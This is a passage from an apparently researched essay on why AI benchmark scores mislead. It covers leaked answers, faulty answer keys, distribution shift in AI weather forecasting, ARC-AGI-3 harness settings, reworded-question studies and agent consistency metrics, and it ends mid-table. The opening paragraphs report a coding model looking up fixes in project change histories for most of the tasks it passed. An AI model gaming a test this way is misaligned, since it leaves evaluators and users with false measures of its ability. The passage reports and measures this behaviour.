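Models can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked the change histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount.

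Copying seems to have inflated the score less than the 63% figure implies, because Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the tasks for which it looked up the answer. Its score dropped by 14 points, but would have dropped by about 55 if the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks.

A clue inside the test material can have a similar effect. The scanned pages in RVL-CDIP carry printed identification codes. When the auditors removed the codes, every model trained on that collection became less accurate, while the general-purpose models not trained on it became slightly more accurate. The trained models had evidently learned to use the codes, which would not help with documents from elsewhere.

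### Fresh questions

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity with a test more directly, by building a new test in the same way as the old one. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had long been the main benchmark for image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of competition had merely fitted programs to the old photographs, since the winners should then have lost the most accuracy.

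Much of the drop came from how the researchers had matched the two sets. They had tried to pick new photographs that people recognised as often as the old ones, but only a few people had looked at each photograph, so some got a high recognition rate by luck and were harder than they seemed. When Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

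In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new grade-school math word problems to match GSM8K, a widely used public benchmark, and kept the new ones private. Some families of language models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost very little. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text also tended to lose more. When drops are this uneven, the public benchmark can rank the wrong system first, whereas on ImageNet all systems dropped about equally, so the original scores were too optimistic but the ranking was still usable.

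Test makers can also plan for such a comparison by keeping some questions or solutions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on the version then in use, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, along with their solutions. The model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant.

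These results show no clear sign that access helped, but the check was too insensitive to rule it out. With only 53 secret solutions in the easier tiers, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the check could easily miss a real ten-point advantage.

### Scores that were too low

Correcting FrontierMath showed that models had been better than their scores. When Epoch AI first published the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. By the time it published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but allowed for 10% to be cautious. It also guessed that the models of the time would never solve more than 70% of the problems in the three easier tiers, even counting every problem that any of them solved in any number of runs.

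Users had already found some errors while running the tests. A January 2026 note in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault in the scoring program. Epoch regraded the stored answers to one problem and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it, which added about two percentage points to each model's score on the 48-problem test.

According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more mistakes in the problems than expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for possible errors, and mathematicians followed up problem by problem. In May, before the human review was finished, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 changed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350.

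All models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many of the test's errors must therefore have caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Claude Fable 5, which led the new rankings, scored 87% on the easier tiers.

The correction probably doesn't explain the whole rise in every case. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article based partly on unofficial rankings, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. The lower score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch repaired 12 of the 48 and removed 7. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 and then solved all 12 repaired ones, its score would have risen only to 29 out of 41, or about 71%. That combination is unlikely, so chance or different test settings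 probably contributed.

When Epoch introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch's website suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. By September 2026, Epoch had declared the tier saturated, because every problem had been solved at least once by some model. Astra solved the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The score doesn't reflect this difference, because FrontierMath checks only the final answer and gives full credit even if a model reached it through a lucky assumption.

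Epoch's next test avoids both leaked answers and wrong answer keys by using questions that nobody had answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI (2026) also tracks when solutions appear. As of 29 October 2026, no model it had tested had training data from later than June, when all the problems were still unsolved. The remaining weak point is the translation of each conjecture into Lean, where a mistake could make the problem easier than the one mathematicians care about.

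## Experiments on rare and unfamiliar inputs

A benchmark can have plenty of questions, a correct answer key and no leaks, and still mislead because its score is an average. Suppose a system is right about 98% of common inputs but only 30% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 30% = 97.3%.

If the rare kind grows to 20% of inputs, the accuracy of the same system falls to

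0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 30% = 84.4%.

Average accuracy can rise even while accuracy on rare inputs falls. A new version that answers 99% of common inputs correctly and none of the rare ones would score 98.0% on the original mix. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about ten rare ones, too few to distinguish reliably between 30% and 60% accuracy on them.

### How inputs and answers change

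In some distribution shifts, only the inputs change, and the right answer to each input stays the same. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that AI weather models forecast temperatures too low for today's climate. Their training data came from a period centred about 25 to 30 years before the one they were forecasting. Two of the models made this error almost only when forecasting the hottest temperatures. The physics of the atmosphere has not changed, but very hot days are now more common.

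Other shifts change how often each outcome occurs, as when the share of ill people in the screening example rose from 1% to 10% while the test's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. This shift is easy to correct for when someone knows the new share. The odds of being ill rose elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the odds that an alarm was true did too, from 90:495 (or 2:11) to 2:1.

The right answer to the same input can also change. For example, "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" has a different answer after a change of government. A developer can often spot new kinds of input by looking at the inputs alone, but needs newly collected answers to detect that the right answers have changed.

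Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. When a program is used at another hospital, the scanners and the share of ill patients may be different, and the doctors may draw the line between ill and healthy somewhere else.

### Shortcuts

A model can do well on familiar data by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer there but not elsewhere. This is called shortcut learning. Suppose 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A program that checks only the colour of the ground labels 95% of these pictures correctly, but it mislabels every cow on a beach.

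Training doesn't discourage this, because in this collection using the colour of the ground reduces error almost as much as using the animal's shape, and colour is much easier to compute. The test pictures come from the same collection and contain the same cue, so the test doesn't expose the problem. The identification codes printed on the scanned pages of RVL-CDIP were a cue of this kind. Auditors discovered their effect by removing them, and experimenters generally have to make a similar change, such as covering the background or collecting pictures of cows on sand.

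Most models probably use a mixture of shortcuts and better evidence, so their accuracy drops on new data but doesn't collapse. The size of the drop is hard to predict from the test score unless the two are consistently related.

### From familiar data to shifted data

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on unfamiliar data too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of many models on data like their training data and on shifted data. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, with one point per model, the points lie close to a line. This was true for variants of two standard image collections, satellite images, pictures from wildlife cameras, and a synthetic task of working out how objects are positioned. The best models on familiar data generally remained the best even where all of them lost accuracy,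 as they did on the rebuilt ImageNet. The relation was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a collection of medical tissue images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used this regularity to estimate accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. The method runs pairs of neural networks on both the familiar and the new data and counts how often the two networks in a pair give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, and the two lines nearly coincide. A developer can therefore find the line from agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the familiar data.

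But two networks that rely on the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when a misleading cue was present, the points formed a crescent instead of a line, and the crescent for agreement lay above the one for accuracy. An accuracy estimate based on agreement would then be too high.

A line that is reliable for the whole dataset can still hide a group of cases where the better model does worse. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 new pictures contain a misleading cue.

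| | Familiar pictures | 900 new pictures without the cue | 100 new pictures with the cue | All 1,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 630 right (70%) | 50 right (50%) | 68% |
| Model B | 90% | 720 right (80%) | 20 right (20%) | 74% |

Model B is more accurate on both familiar and new pictures, as the line predicts, but it is a much worse choice for anyone whose pictures contain the cue. A developer who compares only the overall figures won't notice this, and finding such a group usually requires some idea of what the cue might be.

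### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good subject for such experiments because researchers know what data the AI models learned from and can compare these models with physics-based ones, which do not learn from examples in this way. Physics-based models calculate the movement of the atmosphere from equations that apply whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model.

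Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the AI models had trained. Measured against these values, 2020 had 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

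Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), especially in forecasts of only a few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were the same. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models' forecasts were implicitly capped near the most extreme values in their training data, and thought that newer models that forecast probabilities would probably have similar difficulties. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke said that "physics-based models remain indispensable"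 for the most extreme events.

By October 2026 several groups had questioned this conclusion. One objection is that each of the three AI models forecasts a single number, and their training favours a value in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C and the record is 41°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 39°C, which is below the record and three degrees too low if the high reaches 42°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average would fall further short when only more extreme outcomes are considered, so a growing error does not prove that a model can't extrapolate.

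Judging forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration. In this example, someone who always forecasts 42°C has no error on record days and large errors on most others. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore added comparisons that counted false alarms, and HRES was ahead in those too.

I don't think averaging explains the whole result. HRES produces one possible course of the weather. If it picked one of the four temperatures at random, its mean squared error on record days would be 14, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39°C. To beat the AI models on those days, HRES needed to lean towards extremes, use information that they lacked, or be scored against a more favourable ground truth.

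Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, provide evidence about the lean. Zhang was also the lead author of the original study. The team tested HRES and three AI models on data from 2022 and checked all four against the same estimate of the actual weather. The table converts their rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 records.

| | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
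|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES forecast record heat about one and a half times as often as it occurred. It caught 263 more records than Aurora but also gave 878 more false alarms. On these figures, HRES is the better choice for anyone who considers a missed record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For wind, where all three AI models missed more than 90% of records and HRES missed 62%, that threshold is about two. Biegert and colleagues scored the same forecasts in different ways and got different winners. HRES generally came first when they looked only at record days, while Aurora usually came first when they used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. They also estimated how much information the forecasts contained about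 extremes, setting aside any tendency to forecast too many or too few. The models were broadly similar on this measure, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

The results can also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Besides ERA5, researchers use the HRES analysis, the European Centre's estimate of the weather at the moment each forecast begins. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when errors were measured against ERA5. When errors on the same events were measured against the HRES analysis, HRES had the smallest. For wind, HRES was more accurate on observed records under every combination of the two datasets.

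For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Many of the unmatched cases have a counterpart in the other dataset just a day apart or in a neighbouring grid cell. Still, part of the apparent error in a forecast of an extreme can come from errors in the data used to check it.

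### Forecasts that give probabilities

Weather services usually run a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They use the share of runs that break a record as the probability of a record. Newer AI models also produce many possible outcomes, so the two kinds of model can be compared more fairly.

Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's 50 physics-based runs for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs. The corresponding range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, when London had a record temperature, all 50 physics-based runs were too cool even 12 hours ahead.

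Much of this failure came from a correctable statistical bias. After a standard adjustment, the physics-based forecasts missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as the AI models, but they then predicted records too often. The Brier score penalizes both missed records and false alarms. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw physics-based forecasts, WeatherGen 21% better and the adjusted forecasts 14% better. The AI models were also well calibrated, meaning that records occurred about as often as they predicted.

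Because both AI models had trained partly on HRES analyses, Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, by 7% to 10% at three days, but they missed about half the records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based runs. The study covers only one year of temperatures, which vary smoothly and are easier to forecast than heavy rain.

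Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI models with the physics-based runs, using thresholds at and beyond the records. Their score considers only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold and counts both misses and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the AI models scored 18% to 34% better when the threshold was the record itself, and 55% to 62% better when it was two standard deviations beyond the record. The standard deviation is based on how much each month's maximum varies between years.

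This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 combinations of place and time in the whole year were that hot, and three of the four AI models scored worse on them than the physics-based runs. The AI models did better overall because they raised fewer false alarms, while the physics-based runs predicted such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred. The results for extreme cold are more convincing, since all four AI models beat the physics-based runs on the 203 cases that occurred. For record wind the results were mixed, and the smallest AI model was about 29% worse than the physics-based runs two days ahead.

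*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in forecasts of tropical cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the places where the storm actually went than the physics-based runs did. But FGN and a second AI model underestimated the strongest winds, while the average error of the physics-based runs stayed below 10%. A forecaster in late 2026 would therefore have good reason to prefer AI for record temperatures and a cyclone's path, and physics-based models for its peak winds.

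However, the AI models depend on the physics-based models they compete with. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that the leading AI models learn from reconstructions made with physics-based models and usually get their starting conditions from those models too. If the physics-based models got worse, so would the data the AI models rely on.

### Unprecedented in one place

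A local weather record may be familiar to a model trained on data from the whole world, since a temperature unheard of in London can be ordinary in Madrid. In April 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the highest amount for the region in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The reported explanation is that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

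A day's temperature, wind and pressure can all be within their usual ranges but form a combination that has never occurred before. Almost every day is new by a strict enough definition, since no two states of the atmosphere are identical. Zhang and colleagues mention an argument that, with many measurements, a new case nearly always lies outside the region that the training cases enclose. They therefore used a simpler rule and counted a case as unfamiliar if at least one measurement was more extreme than any in the training data for that place and month.

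A more direct experiment removes events from the training data and tests whether the model can still handle them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which FourCastNet, an older AI model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. The researchers trained their model, StormGen, without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. Many of these were longer and more intense than anything in the training data.

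StormGen had an easier task than a forecaster. Its developers told it to produce an extreme storm, so it only had to generate storms in the right range, whereas a forecaster must also determine whether a particular storm will become extreme. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a model trained on examples can only produce outputs that fall between them.

### ARC-AGI

Researchers have tried to test the same ability in language models with puzzles that nobody has seen before. François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of such puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. A harder version followed in March 2025,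 and the winner of that year's competition solved 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggested that AI systems fail at tasks people find easy because the systems rely on surface features where people use abstract reasoning.

The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The player must work out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

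The designers tried to make every game new by avoiding letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. To check that two of their own games differed enough, they tested whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times, to make sure nobody could pass any level after the first by luck.

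According to the foundation, which tested about 500 members of the public, people can solve all of the games, though this doesn't mean that every person solved every game. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who completed the same level, so it is not an accuracy in the usual sense. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results, on games that the foundation had not released to the public. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

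| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Since the model and the games were the same, the gap mostly reflects what Astra could retain from one move to the next. The 62.7% score therefore doesn't show that more than a third of the games were too unfamiliar for it. People playing these games also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they played. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize writes that before the launch it had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

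The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models, because all of them face the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because only the lower figure comes from the standard set-up. Under that set-up, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large. The low scores of earlier models also partly reflected their test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public ranking had got past the first.

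### What counts as unfamiliar

These results show that AI can handle some unfamiliar inputs. Astra learned the rules of games it had not been shown, and AI forecasts of record heat and cold are now often better than physics-based ones. But good results on common inputs, or on one kind of unfamiliar input, do not guarantee good results on another. For example, a weather model can predict a cyclone's location correctly but get its strongest winds wrong. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

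It is also hard to establish how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation argues that developers can defeat a test of novelty without seeing its hidden questions. They can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. A hidden puzzle is then likely to resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. As evidence, it describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC-AGI's colour code.

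People outside OpenAI cannot easily check whether Astra had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Even if they could, it would be unclear how much practice should disqualify a result, since the human players had probably played video games before too.

Researchers can list every storm in a weather model's training data and retrain the model without some of them. The training text of a large language model is too vast for that, and usually secret. Its developers would have to find every paraphrase, translation and close variant of a given fact or puzzle, then pay to train the model again. Testers mostly use questions written after training ended instead. This keeps the exact question out of the training data, but similar questions may still be there.

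## Experiments that reword or repeat the same task

Even if a question appeared in a model's training data, experimenters can test how much the model's success depends on the question's exact form. They keep the problem the same but change something that should not matter to a competent solver, such as the wording, the names and numbers, or an irrelevant detail. They can also run the model again on the unchanged question. Because each altered question is compared with its original, a difference in score comes from the change or from chance, not from a harder topic. These experiments test an everyday version of what Bastounis and colleagues call consistent reasoning, using rewordings that people might type.

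### School mathematics

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Language models of the time solved many fewer of the altered problems, though telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Another set added a detail to each problem that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. The largest drop on this set was about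 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models then available, dropped between 17 and 18 points.

Some of these details are not clearly irrelevant. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and Oliver might throw away a small kiwi. In another problem, the reader must work out what a shopper should spend now, "assuming" that prices were 10% lower last year, and could easily think the 10% should be used. A model that uses it has misread an odd question, as some people would. Giving pupils the same questions would show how much of the loss is specific to machines.

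Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that *GSM-Symbolic* treated the variation between its 50 versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning, although some variation is inevitable. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of four points, so its scores on 50 versions would typically range from about 71% to 89%. They also pointed out that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Neither objection explains the losses of 17 points or more when irrelevant details were added.

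For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues wrote two slightly altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original method of solution still worked on the first version but failed on the second. On the second version, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 13. In some failures, the model applied the old method without checking whether it still fitted. But the second version may also be harder for someone who has never seen the originals, so only part of the loss may come from familiarity with them.

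Changing the numbers in a puzzle can make it impossible. The Apple study that reported collapsing accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi also used a river-crossing puzzle, adding more and more pairs of people who had to share a boat. Alex Lawsen pointed out in 2025 that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The study had counted every reply to those versions as a failure.

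### Medical questions without the familiar answer

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a similar change to multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which should then be the right choice. A clinician checked the altered questions and kept 68 in which it was. A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option, but one that picks the most familiar match will choose wrongly.

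All six models in the study lost accuracy. The loss ranged from about 9 percentage points (6 of the 68 questions) for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to about 38 points (26 questions) for Llama 3.3 70B. With so few questions, the smaller loss is only weak evidence of a real decline. For instance, if DeepSeek-R1 missed eight questions it had previously solved and solved two it had previously missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

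The altered questions also set a different kind of task. Medical exams usually ask for the best available option, so a candidate can succeed by ranking the options. Choosing "none of the other answers" requires rejecting every alternative outright, and a second-best treatment may still be defensible. The clinician's review reduces this problem but does not remove it, because doctors can disagree about when a second-best treatment is wrong. Neither version resembles a consultation, where the doctor has no list of answers to choose from. Still, the large losses show that a high score on the original exam did not establish that these models could recognise when every option was wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about those in use in late 2026.

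### Fifteen models and twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It is the published study by the Princeton researchers whose comments to NIST called accuracy necessary but insufficient. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

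Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results could still vary, because rounding in the calculations depends on such things as how busy the server is. The agents also attempted the tasks under three kinds of changed conditions:

- In the reworded tasks, GPT-4o had rewritten each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
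- In another set of runs, one in five calls to an outside tool ran into a simulated fault, such as a timeout, from which the agent might or might not recover.
- Other runs changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example, or "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

From these runs the team calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures compare |
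|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, each divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
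| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

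Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, which is surprising because a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than a typo. Most leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on the open web it can start a completely different search.

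But some of the rewordings may have changed the question. One example asks for the population of a capital city according to the most recent census, while a rewritten version asks only for "recent census data", so a figure from an older census could also be correct. The team instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, then removed formatting remnants and anything shorter than ten characters, but neither step would catch the missing word "most". The loss from rewording may therefore include cases where the agent correctly answered a slightly different question.

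Predictability improved unevenly. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, models did not get better at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some of the newest got worse.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measure whether outcomes repeat by calculating (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging it over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

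Suppose Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Its consistency is (2 × 1 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 1 on the tasks it solves and (2 × 0 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 1 on the others, so its overall consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
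| Chance of five successes in five runs of a random task | 80% | 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 99.97% |

A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised would prefer A, because it can find out which requests A mishandles and send those to a person. A programmer who can test each result and try again would prefer B, which will almost certainly succeed within five attempts. Consistency is therefore not always useful, and even an agent that fails every task would get a perfect consistency score.

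This complicates the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. If a model's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Weak models can look consistent because they fail nearly every time, which may be one reason the smaller models did well. Two of the three robustness measures were close to their maximum, so they could not rise much. The overall score could lag behind accuracy even if agents were becoming more useful in every way that matters to users.

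Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because it sometimes gets four or five results the same by luck. For Agent B, the expected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36. Since this error raises scores, the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found in even the newest models is probably real. It is less certain that this would hold for other tasks and set-ups. The researchers used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single set of tools and instructions for each, and they acknowledge that other set-ups could give quite different results.

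They discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a model that is always right is also consistent. They accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several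 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon at 80% success is much shorter:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

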